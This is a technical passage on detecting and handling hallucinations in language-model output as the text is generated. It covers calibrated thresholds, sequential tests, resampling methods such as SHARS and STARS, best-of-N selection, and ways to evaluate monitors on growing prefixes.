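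Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$, the monitor raises Llama-3.3-70B's total score when $w$ is above 0.26. When $w$ is above about 1.02, never answering scores higher than using the monitor. The monitor is therefore better than both answering without it and never answering only when $w$ is between those two values.

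The monitor looks useful here largely because the model is so often wrong. About 80% of the answers it halted were wrong, but so were 72% of all the answers the model attempted. If the monitor halted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a model that was wrong only 10% of the time, it would remove 8 wrong answers and 49 right ones out of every 100. $w$ would have to be about 6 to justify that.

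These halting rates are much worse than the 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate on long answers. SimpleQA's questions are harder, and a single high-scoring token ends the answer. Obeso and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. A higher threshold would let through more right answers but also more wrong ones.

### Calibration

The rejection rule requires a probability of error, but many monitors produce a score that only ranks items. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items that receive 0.3 are wrong. To check this, a builder can group labelled items by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its items that are wrong.

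A deliberate choice in training can make a monitor's scores poorly calibrated. When 5% of tokens are hallucinated, TokenHD's loss counts each of them 19 times as heavily as a correct token, so the loss is lowest when a token with a true risk of 5% gets a score of 0.5. Someone who read that score as a 50% risk would reject a lot of correct text.

Calibration also depends on how common errors are. If a monitor is calibrated on text with 30% errors, its scores will be too high on text with 10%. Provided that the errors look alike in both, the correction multiplies the odds of an error by

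$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.3/0.7} \approx 0.26$$

so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.21. A new generator, subject or prompt style can change the error rate, so each calls for a fresh calibration check.

Recalibration makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't make a weak monitor strong. Itkin found that rescaling the scores didn't change the rate at which evidence of an error builds up. Fitting a more flexible increasing curve raised that rate by only 12%.

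A calibrated score doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are right. A calibrated monitor gives 80 of the answers a 10% chance of being right, and 8 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and 12 of those are right. If the monitor rejects the first group, it discards 8 of the 20 right answers, a false positive rate of 40%, even though each answer in that group is probably wrong.

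### Controlling false alarms over a whole answer

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set a threshold that limits how often the monitor ever flags a correct run, however many times it checks. They developed it for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps. The procedure works with any risk score:

1. Collect labelled runs and keep those that ended in a correct result.
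2. Score each run at every step and record its highest risk score.
3. Sort these highest scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.

Suppose a monitor is calibrated on 100 correct runs, each represented by the highest score from any of its checks. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of correct runs will raise a false alarm, the threshold should be the 96th lowest of these scores. It is higher than the 90th to allow for chance in the sample. At the same confidence level, the method needs at least 29 correct runs for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Using the highest score from each run also allows for dependence between neighbouring checks.

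Entirely correct answers would be hard to collect for long factual tasks. If 10% of entities are wrong and errors are independent, only 1.5% of answers with 40 entities are entirely correct. A builder could instead record the highest score among the correct entities in each answer and use those scores to set the threshold. This would limit the chance that the first flag in an answer is false. It could not cover later flags, because once the system replaces a passage, the rest of the answer no longer resembles the calibration data.

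#### Accumulating evidence

Sadhuka and colleagues combine this threshold with a score that builds up evidence over the run. The theory comes from e-processes, which are running scores that start at 1. If the run is correct, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the monitor stops, so the chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies the same rule token by token to detect hidden marks in generated text.

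Suppose a check gives a high risk reading 10% of the time in correct runs and 40% of the time in incorrect ones, independently at each step. A high reading multiplies the running score by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low reading multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. In a correct run the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, as the theory requires. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the score has to reach 20. Two high readings bring it only to 16, so an alarm takes at least three.

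This method suits tasks that keep going wrong, but a wrong date may produce only one high reading. Detection is even slower when the text starts out correct. After ten low readings, the score has fallen to 0.017, and six high readings in a row are needed to raise it to 20.

In real use the probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the ratio from all the scores so far. Because the estimate is imperfect, they set the threshold with the three steps above instead of using $1/\alpha$. These are their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false alarm limit of 40%:

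| Method | Correct runs flagged | Incorrect runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, flagged below a 40% chance of success | 60% | 84% |
| Highest-score threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |
| Highest-score threshold on accumulated evidence | 31% | 78% |

A limit of 40% is loose. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early reduced token use to 84% of the original but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

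#### Detecting the moment an answer goes wrong

An older method, CUSUM, handles an error that begins partway through. It adds up the evidence at each token and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is what the monitor observes at token $t$, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of that observation in hallucinated and correct text. With CUSUM, a long correct beginning no longer makes a later hallucination harder to detect. In exchange, CUSUM controls the average number of correct tokens between false alarms rather than the chance of ever raising one.

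Itkin tested this approach and several simpler ones on RAGTruth, with thresholds set to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, caught 24% of hallucinations when combined with CUSUM, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens from the start of the hallucination. A classifier that scored each token separately caught 40%, with an average delay of 17.9 tokens. The typical hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens long, so many of these alarms come after the passage has ended.

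In theory, the best possible detector would need about 1.3 tokens. The true minimum is probably higher, because that estimate treats successive observations as independent when they are not. Most of the recurrent network's advantage over a simple linear classifier came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. A builder with limited time should therefore improve the per-token score first.

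#### Other guarantees and their limits

Some methods limit errors in the output instead of false alarms. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains that Learn-then-Test chooses a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a stated confidence, while conformal risk control limits the average error rate. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies this approach, using calibration data to decide when a model should stop reasoning, including when a problem looks unsolvable. Such a target suits a system that abstains, because the operator can state an acceptable error rate directly.

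Other methods test a whole answer for hallucination. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) compares several scores with those from prompts that didn't lead to hallucinations, and limits false alarms for the combined verdict. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the distribution of token entropies and proves a guarantee that allows for answers of different lengths.

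Guarantees based on calibration data hold only if the new text resembles that data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out examples but claims no formal guarantee, partly for this reason. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how badly the assumptions can fail, reporting that a family of sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. The paper also notes that none of the methods it reviews limits the damage from responding to a false alarm. For a hallucination monitor, that damage depends on $q$ and $c$, which a limit on false alarms does not account for.

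### Should one threshold serve the whole answer?

Errors aren't always spread evenly through an answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used a second model to score how well the source supported each fact. These are averages over the eight document lengths for long summaries of Wikipedia articles:

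| Generator | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's support scores fall steadily, while Mistral's are lowest at the start. These scores aren't error rates, because the method compares each fact with one source sentence at a time and can give a low score to a true fact that combines two. A different evaluator rated Llama's summaries 79–87% faithful overall.

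The decline doesn't seem inevitable in summaries, because support in human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. Yang and colleagues found that Llama gave much more attention to its own earlier text when writing its last sentence, while Mistral's attention hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish the cause. In a separate test, summarising the document in chunks and merging the results raised support in the last fifth of Llama's summaries from 0.64 to 0.75.

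If a monitor catches 70% of wrong entities and flags 10% of correct ones throughout an answer, 27% of its flags are right where 5% of entities are wrong, and 64% are right where 20% are wrong. A score that ignores position therefore understates the risk in the part of the answer with more errors. Calibrating the score by position corrects this. The rejection rule can then use the same cutoff throughout, if the harm from false positives and false negatives and the quality of replacements don't change.

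The costs probably change over the course of an answer. An early error can affect more of the text, which raises $L$, the cost of missing it, and favours a lower threshold near the start. Late errors may be harder to repair. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 as the model ran short of well-learned facts. Another guess from the same model helps little at that point, so ending the answer is often better.

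Lu, Pan and colleagues found that their monitor had low recall near the start of the text when the threshold was fixed, which is another reason to set a lower threshold there. This would catch more early errors but also raise more false flags. The monitor's early flags were no more trustworthy than its late ones, so the case for a lower early threshold depends on the greater harm that early errors do.

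Setting a separate threshold for each part of an answer takes more data than setting a single one. Suppose a builder wants 95% confidence that the chance of any false flag in an answer is below 10%. The builder could divide both the 10% chance of a false flag and the 5% chance of exceeding that limit equally among five parts of the answer. Each part then has a 2% limit at 99% confidence, which takes at least 228 labelled answers, compared with 29 for a single threshold. The labelled answers should come from the generator in use, since thresholds fitted to Llama's late errors would be wrong for Mistral.

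## Rejecting text and resampling until it passes

A system can respond to a flag by discarding the text and having the generator write replacements until one passes. Li and colleagues do this sentence by sentence in SHARS (Segment-wise HAllucination Rejection Sampling). SHARS works with any detector, but they built one for it called HalluSE. HalluSE prompts the generator with questions about its own claims, so it needs no source document or web search.

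### How SHARS handles a sentence

PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the steps of Li and colleagues' method and the SHARS figures that follow:

1. The generator writes a sentence.
2. A language model splits the sentence into claims and pairs each claim with the person or thing it is about.
3. It writes several questions about each claim, and the generator answers each question several times.
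4. HalluSE measures how much the answers to each question differ in meaning. It flags the claim if the average over the questions exceeds a threshold.
5. If every claim passes, the sentence stays. If only some pass, a language model writes a new sentence from those. If none pass, SHARS discards the sentence and the generator writes another.
6. SHARS stops when the answer ends, when it reaches a length limit, or when $N$ sentences in a row contain no claim that passes.

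Suppose the generator writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge is 1,149 metres long and opened in 1930". If the length passes the check but the date fails, the generator continues from "The Sydney Harbour Bridge is 1,149 metres long".

SHARS keeps a rejected sentence in the generator's context while the generator writes the next one. This makes the generator more likely to move on to a different fact than to repeat the rejected one. HalluSE doesn't include the rejected sentence when it samples answers, because the sentence could influence them.

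### Semantic entropy

If a generator knows a fact, its answers to a question about that fact should agree, however it words them. Semantic entropy measures this agreement. It groups the sampled answers into clusters $C_i$ that share a meaning, then computes

$$H_s = -\sum_i p(C_i)\ln p(C_i), \qquad p(C_i) = \sum_{y \in C_i} p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the generator's probability for answer $y$. A simpler estimate, used in *HalluScan* (2026), takes each cluster's share of the sampled answers as its probability. Two answers go in the same cluster if each implies the other. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and had a second language model judge whether one implied another.

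Here are three invented sets of ten answers to the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" The ten answers in each set are all worded differently, so the ordinary entropy of each set's texts is $\ln 10$, about 2.30.

| What the ten answers say | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 ten times | 2.30 | 0 |
| 1932 five times, 1930 three times, 1923 twice | 2.30 | 1.03 |
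| 1930 ten times | 2.30 | 0 |

Semantic entropy picks out the second case, in which the generator is unsure. In the third, the generator has learned the wrong date, and it gets the same score as it would if it knew the right one. The lay summary of Li and colleagues' paper calls the text that SHARS keeps "verified", but HalluSE checks only that the generator answers consistently.

The formula also doesn't compare the answers with the claim. If the generator wrote 1930 by chance but answers 1932 all ten times, the entropy is zero and the wrong date passes. An implementation should also check that the claim matches the most common answer.

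High semantic entropy isn't always a sign of error. "Which novel did she write?" has several right answers if she wrote several novels, so HalluSE tells the generator to list every valid answer. "When did the bridge open?" could refer to many bridges, so HalluSE keeps each claim together with its subject. In a test with Qwen3-32B on FactualBio, a set of paragraph-length biographies, these changes raised the AUC from 0.66 for ordinary semantic entropy to 0.73. The extra questioning gained little over the much simpler method of asking the model how likely each claim was to be true, which reached 0.70.

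### Results on biographies

The main test used FActScore, the percentage of an answer's atomic facts that a knowledge source supports (Min, Krishna and colleagues, *FActScore*, 2023). An atomic fact is a short statement containing one piece of information. The results here are for Qwen3-32B with no length limit. SHARS-Info favours more information, and SHARS-Prec favours precision, meaning the share of stated facts that are supported.

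| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS-Info | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS-Prec | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Self-Endorse, the best of the competing methods, keeps facts that several sampled answers agree on. SHARS-Info halved the number of unsupported facts and produced more supported ones than greedy decoding.

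Some of the gain could come from declining the hardest prompts. We can put a rough limit on this by assuming that greedy decoding's answers to the declined prompts were of average length and entirely wrong. Dropping those answers would raise greedy decoding's precision to about 56% at SHARS-Info's response rate and 63% at SHARS-Prec's. Both settings had much higher precision than that, so most of the improvement must come from more accurate text in the answers they did give.

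FActScore may also overstate the method's benefit. *Core*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, found that adding obvious or repetitive claims can inflate the score. A detector that rewards consistent answers will score obvious facts, such as that a politician held office, higher than details that only some samples get right. The rise in supported facts therefore doesn't establish that readers learn more.

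SHARS also helped other models, raising precision by 16 to 24 points on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. With FactAlign, a training method that rewards factual sentences, precision rose from 53.1% to 80.6%.

#### The cost of the questions

SHARS uses about 10 to 50 times as much compute as greedy decoding because it samples and compares many answers to check each sentence. In a hypothetical setup with three claims per sentence, two questions per claim and five sampled answers per question, the generator writes 30 answers to check one sentence. Comparing every pair of answers to the same question in both directions takes another 120 judgements. Self-Endorse needed two to three times as much compute as SHARS to reach the same precision.

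Much of this questioning may be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with token entropy, precision was still 70.1%. Judging by precision alone, most of the gain over greedy decoding came from rejecting and rewriting text, and semantic entropy added only a few points. A trained probe is an obvious substitute to try, since it runs alongside the generator and the probes described earlier detected errors in long answers much better than semantic entropy did.

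### Rewriting a sentence or discarding it

Many sentences mix true and false claims. Li and colleagues tested having SHARS discard these sentences instead of rewriting them. They also tested two ways of drawing the next sentence, either leaving the rejected one in the context, as described above, or sampling again at a higher temperature.

| Next sentence | Mixed sentences | Prompts answered | Precision | Relative time |
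|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rejected one | Rewritten | 91.8% | 69.4% | 1.00 |
| Sampled again | Rewritten | 95.6% | 64.8% | 1.01 |
| Follows the rejected one | Discarded | 54.4% | 73.5% | 1.60 |
| Sampled again | Discarded | 40.1% | 76.2% | 1.55 |

Without rewriting, the response rate fell from 91.8% to 54.4%, and the system took 60% longer. Precision rose by only 4 points, some of which may come from answering fewer hard prompts.

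An example shows why the drop is so large. Suppose a sentence has three correct claims and one wrong one, and the monitor has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If one flag is enough to discard the sentence, it is kept only when the monitor misses the error and passes all three correct claims, which happens 22% of the time if the verdicts are independent. Three such sentences in a row would all be discarded 48% of the time. If SHARS rewrites sentences with only some claims flagged, it discards a sentence like this only when the monitor flags all four claims, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

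Small and medium-sized models rewrote sentences better when given a list of the claims that passed than when shown the original sentence and told which parts to delete. The list leaves out the errors the detector found, so the model can't copy them. But it may also lose a qualification. If the splitter turns "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" into the claim that the Wall is visible, the rewrite could assert the myth. Running the detector again on the rewritten sentence would catch some of these errors but would take more computation.

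### The errors that remain

A passage that gets through the monitor after several rejections may look safer than one that passes immediately, but it isn't. Let $e$ be the chance that a new draw is wrong, $R$ the monitor's recall and $F$ its false positive rate. If the draws and verdicts are independent, the share of accepted text that is wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-R)}{e(1-R) + (1-e)(1-F)}$$

With 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the monitor passes 30% of wrong sentences and 90% of right ones. If half of the generator's sentences are wrong, 15% of all sampled sentences are wrong and pass, while 45% are right and pass, so 25% of accepted sentences are wrong.

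| Chance that a draw is wrong | Accepted sentences that are wrong | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 57% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 86% | 3.0 |

Correct text is three times as likely as incorrect text to pass the monitor, so resampling until the text passes divides the odds of an error by three. If the model gets a fact wrong 95% of the time, the odds of an error fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is still an error rate of about 86%. To reduce the error rate to 10%, the monitor would have to catch about 99.5% of errors at the same false positive rate.

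Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same limit for systems that choose at random among the candidates that pass, or equivalently take the first to pass in random order. If a draw passes with probability $s$ and is both right and passes with probability $a$, the chance of ending with a right answer within $N$ draws is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The share of accepted answers that are right is $a/s$, which doesn't depend on the number of draws $N$. More draws only make it more likely that at least one answer passes.

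#### Averages hide the worst facts

A generator's average error rate is a poor predictor of how many errors remain after resampling. Suppose a generator has a 5% chance of error on half of its facts and a 95% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. If the system resamples until every fact passes, 44% of the accepted facts are wrong. With a 50% chance of error on every fact, 25% would be wrong.

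Difficulty varies this way in real tasks too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar's estimate, using each problem's measured success rate, is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

#### Does stopping limit the damage?

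SHARS limits how many times it resamples, so it avoids the worst version of this problem. The table shows figures per 100 facts for the same mixture of easy and hard facts, but the system now leaves a fact out after a set number of failures.

| Tries allowed | Right | Wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 56 | 43 | 1 |
| No limit | 56 | 44 | 0 |

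Allowing three tries instead of one recovers 9 correct facts but lets in 16 wrong ones. Going from three to ten adds 2 correct facts and 12 wrong ones. This illustrates the rule from the previous section that a replacement helps only if it is sufficiently less likely to be wrong than the text it replaces.

Stopping works best when the generator has no information about the subject. If 95% of draws are wrong and SHARS stops after three failed checks in a row, the answer runs 2.3 sentences on average before stopping, and about 2 of them are wrong. If only 5% of draws are wrong, the answer almost always reaches its end, with a 2% chance of a false stop over ten sentences. The limit has to be low because, with a limit of ten failed checks, the answer with 95% wrong draws would average 54 sentences before stopping.

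Stopping helps less when an otherwise sound answer contains one hard fact. If the system tries the same fact up to three times, it accepts a wrong version 60% of the time and a right one 10% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it ends a good answer early. Moving on to a different fact after a rejection avoids many of these errors and early stops, which may explain why precision was higher when the next sentence followed the rejected one.

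These calculations treat the verdicts as independent, but with semantic entropy the verdict depends mainly on the question. If the generator's answers vary when it is asked what year the bridge opened, "1932" and "1930" will both tend to fail, however many times the system resamples. If it consistently gives the same wrong year, that year will pass on the first attempt, and the limit on failures will have no effect.

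### Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

A system can also draw a fixed number of candidates and keep the one with the best score. This is known as best-of-$N$. The tree search in Monitoring Decoding does something similar with short blocks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calls this kind of selection "ranking", as opposed to accepting or rejecting each candidate independently. Ranking is more vulnerable to errors the monitor misses, because it selects for extreme scores.

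Suppose the same monitor scores a set of candidates, half of which are wrong. Of the wrong candidates, 2% (1% of all candidates) get a higher trust score than any right one. These might be invented details phrased in a way that the monitor associates with reliable text. Another 28% score high, as most right candidates do, and the remaining 70% score low. Of the right candidates, 90% score high and 10% score low.

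| Candidates drawn | Highest-scoring candidate is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 300 | 4% |

Drawing a few candidates helps because the system can avoid those with low scores. With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one comes from the blind spot, in which case the system always selects a candidate from there. If the system instead took the first candidate that passed the threshold, it would be right in 75% of the cases where one passed, regardless of the limit on draws.

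Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring one approaches the accuracy of text in the top score range. If the highest scores are reliable, ranking candidates works better than accepting any that pass a threshold. A monitor's overall AUC doesn't show whether those scores are reliable, because the top range may contain only a tiny share of the test items.

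#### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have measured this effect with reward models. In the usual experiment, a large "gold" model stands in for human judges, and a weaker "proxy" model, trained on the gold model's preferences, chooses among the candidates. The gold model then scores the candidates the proxy chose.

The original study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As selection by the proxy became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score was too favourable. Larger generators scored higher overall, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores stayed about the same, so using a better generator didn't correct the proxy's errors.

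A smaller experiment in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used proxies trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Their rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. Performance again improved with more candidates up to a point, then got worse.

More training data improves the results slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and used them to pick from up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain in gold score, measured at the best number of candidates for each proxy, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by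 about 40%.

These scorers judge preference, so a hallucination monitor could start to do harm at a very different point. But the same mechanism can operate whenever an imperfect score is used to choose among many candidates, as it is here. A builder should choose the number of candidates by checking the selected text with a scorer that wasn't used to select it, because the monitor's own score will keep rising even if the text gets worse.

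*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work in which the average reward from best-of-$N$ did not improve with more candidates, and a form of rejection sampling reduced the problem. Rejection sampling can still fail if the threshold is so strict that only text from the monitor's blind spot can pass, because the system will keep drawing until it finds some.

#### Checking a candidate several times

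Running more checks on each candidate can also fail, because some wrong answers pass most of the checks. In Iyengar's data, a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept such an answer.

Taking a majority vote over many checks can leave more errors in the accepted text than using a single check. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong. Half of the wrong candidates pass each check 60% of the time and the other half never pass, while right candidates pass 90% of the time. With one check, 30% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones pass, so 25% of accepted candidates are wrong. With a majority vote over many checks, nearly 50% of wrong candidates and nearly 100% of right ones pass, so about 33% of accepted candidates are wrong.

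In the limit of many candidates, majority voting lowers precision whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Whether majority voting helps therefore depends on the task, and a builder has to measure it.

### STARS: the same loop with a general reward score

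Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, use rejection sampling to make text more helpful, less harmful or more positive. Their method generates blocks with a fixed number of tokens, so unlike SHARS it doesn't wait for a sentence to end. It also accepts blocks at random, with a probability that depends on the score:

$$\alpha_k = \min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_k - \tau_k}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

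Here $r_k$ is the reward for the prompt and all the text up to the end of block $k$, $\tau_k$ is the threshold and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. A block at or above the threshold always passes. If the threshold is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, a block with a reward of 0.3 passes 14% of the time. The threshold rises in equal steps through the answer, which makes the early blocks easy to accept and keeps the computation manageable.

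That schedule is a poor fit for factual errors, because early ones can do the most damage to the rest of the text. The reward also covers the whole prefix, so a bad block accepted early could lower the score of every block after it while the threshold keeps rising. The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of tries. If the reward is still 0.3 when the threshold reaches 0.7, a block passes about once in 55 draws. A version for factual errors would need a stopping rule like SHARS's.

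Quamar and colleagues compared STARS with best-of-$N$ on six models and three datasets, using about ten complete answers for best-of-$N$ to match the compute. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge to measure how often each method's text beat ordinary decoding. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates for helpful and harmless answers were 73.3% for STARS and 74.6% for best-of-$N$. STARS had the higher win rate in 10 of all 18 comparisons, and the difference was never more than 3.2 points. With 300 prompts per test, gaps of that size could easily be noise. Rejecting text early therefore worked about as well as choosing among finished answers.

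The scorers may have limited how well STARS performed. Quamar and colleagues say they use step-level reward models because ordinary ones have trouble with partial text. But the two scorers they name are a general-purpose reward model and a sentiment classifier.

STARS raised DeepSeek-7B's win rate against the 405-billion-parameter Llama from 49.3% to 61.6%, but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 50.7% to 41.6%. Only two of the six small models did better against the large one with STARS than with ordinary decoding.

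## Testing a monitor on partial text

Testing a monitor takes two experiments, because a monitor can locate errors well and still make answers worse, or improve answers even when its flags are no better than chance. In a scoring test, the monitor reads existing text and changes nothing. In an intervention test, it acts while the generator writes, and the tester compares the results with answers written without it. Both tests rely on labels that mark which statements are wrong, and some of those labels are mistaken.

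### Scoring prefixes as they grow

The scoring test starts from answers in which someone has already marked the errors:

1. Set some answers aside and use them to choose the threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate, such as 10%.
2. Replay each remaining answer. Show the monitor the prompt and the first token, then the first two tokens, and so on. Record each score before revealing the next token, and never revise it.
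3. Find the first flag on each error, and count every flag on correct text.
4. Report recall at the chosen false positive rate, the detection delay, and the number of false flags per answer.

Later text can affect a monitor's scores unnoticed, for example if the code rescales them by the average for the whole answer or finds entity boundaries in the finished text. A tester can check for this by cutting some answers short at random points, rerunning the monitor, and confirming that the scores before the cut stay the same.

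Monitors with different tokenizers need a common set of labels. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) marks errors by character position, then labels every token that overlaps a marked passage. Delays should also be measured in the generator's tokens, whichever tokenizer the monitor uses.

#### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of tokens the generator writes between the start of an error and the first flag. Averaging only over the errors a monitor catches can make a monitor that misses most errors look fast. Suppose ten answers each contain one error that starts 80 tokens before the end, and a monitor catches three of the errors, each after 12 tokens. Its average delay is 12 tokens over the three caught errors, but about 60 over all ten if each miss counts as 80.

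Itkin reports the delay both with and without missed hallucinations. The recurrent network's delay of 11.5 tokens counts only the 24% of hallucinations it caught. When each miss is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens remaining, the delay is 56 to 66 tokens. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a delay of 1.2 tokens and a recall of 68.4%, but that recall is measured per token, so it doesn't show how many errors the monitor missed completely. A clearer measure is the share of all errors flagged within 0, 5, 10 and 20 tokens.

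The test also needs a rule for what happens after a false alarm. When Itkin allowed one false alarm per 50 correct tokens instead of one per 200, the recurrent network's recall fell from 32% to 19%, although a looser limit should help it catch more errors. This is probably because only the first alarm in each answer counted, so a correct alarm after a false one was ignored. This rule suits a system that stops at the first alarm, but not one that repairs the text and continues.

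A monitor's computing time adds to the delay in detecting an error if the generator keeps writing during the check. If each check takes 0.1 seconds, a generator running at 50 tokens a second writes five more tokens before the check finishes.

A monitor can have a good average score and still react slowly to errors. On reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, Lu, Pan and colleagues compared their monitor with a simpler one that averages hidden states over the whole prefix. Across all prefixes, their monitor had an AUC of 87.3% and the simpler one 86.7%, but at the last step the figures were 72.7% and 61.1%. The simpler monitor also did much worse on measures of how it responded when errors began and ended.

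#### How the scoring unit changes the result

For example, two answers might each have 100 tokens and ten entities. One is entirely correct, and the other has an invented 12-token citation and a wrong 3-token date. Monitor A flags every token of the citation and nothing else. Monitor B flags the last tokens of the citation and the date, but also one token in a correct entity in each answer.

| Unit | A: recall | A: false positive rate | B: recall | B: false positive rate |
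|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 80% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Entity | 50% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Whole answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Monitor A looks far better than monitor B when they are scored on each token. When they are scored on each entity, B finds both errors and A misses the date. When they are scored on whole answers, A makes no mistakes, but B also flags the clean answer, so its flags don't show which answers contain errors.

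The unit of scoring should match what the system does after a flag. Entity scores matter most if the system replaces entities, and whole-answer scores matter most if one flag stops the answer. Token recall is especially misleading for signals like the one Snel and Oh studied, which is strong only on the first token of an error. Flagging one token of a seven-token error gives 14% token recall, but it is enough to reject the passage.

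### Running each prompt with and without the monitor

In the intervention test, the generator answers each prompt with the monitor on and with it off, using the same settings and random seed. The two answers should be identical until the monitor's first rejection. Repeating the test with several seeds matters because a single answer may be unrepresentative. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) raises this problem with RAGTruth, where a model that hallucinated in the recorded answer might not do so in most other answers to the same prompt.

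| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Remaining errors | False statements per answer, and as a share of all statements |
| Correct statements lost | Statements that were right without the monitor and are missing or wrong with it |
| Refusals | Share of prompts with no answer, separating those the generator would have got right |
| Fluency | Comparisons by readers who don't know which answer is which |
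| Time | Average and slowest times, including every extra model, on the same hardware |

Counting only the remaining errors would favour a monitor that deletes most of the text. Accuracy on attempted questions has a similar flaw, as Obeso and colleagues showed in their halting experiment.

The report should give repaired and spoiled answers separately. Suppose a monitor repairs 30 of 300 answers and spoils 20. The net gain is 3.3 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 7.9 points, so the monitor may not help.

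Repeating the test at several thresholds is also useful. In *HALMES*, which works on models that describe images, raising the allowed false positive rate from 5% to 10% led to more hallucinations in the output. A looser threshold normally catches more errors, so measuring recall alone would not reveal this problem.

### Why better answers don't prove the flags were accurate

Replacing text can reduce errors even if the monitor picks the text at random, as long as the replacements are more accurate than the original. Suppose 30% of a generator's statements are wrong, and a slower search produces replacements that are wrong 20% of the time, whatever they replace. The monitor has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, so it rejects 28% of the statements.

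| System | Statements replaced | Statements still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0% | 30% |
| Random flags at the monitor's rate | 28% | 27% |
| Search used for every statement | 100% | 20% |
| Monitor's flags | 28% | 15% |

This monitor beats both controls, so its flags must carry information about errors. Comparing it only with the unmonitored generator would not have shown this, because a monitor that rejected 60% of statements at random would still cut the error rate from 30% to 24%.

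#### Random flags at the same rate

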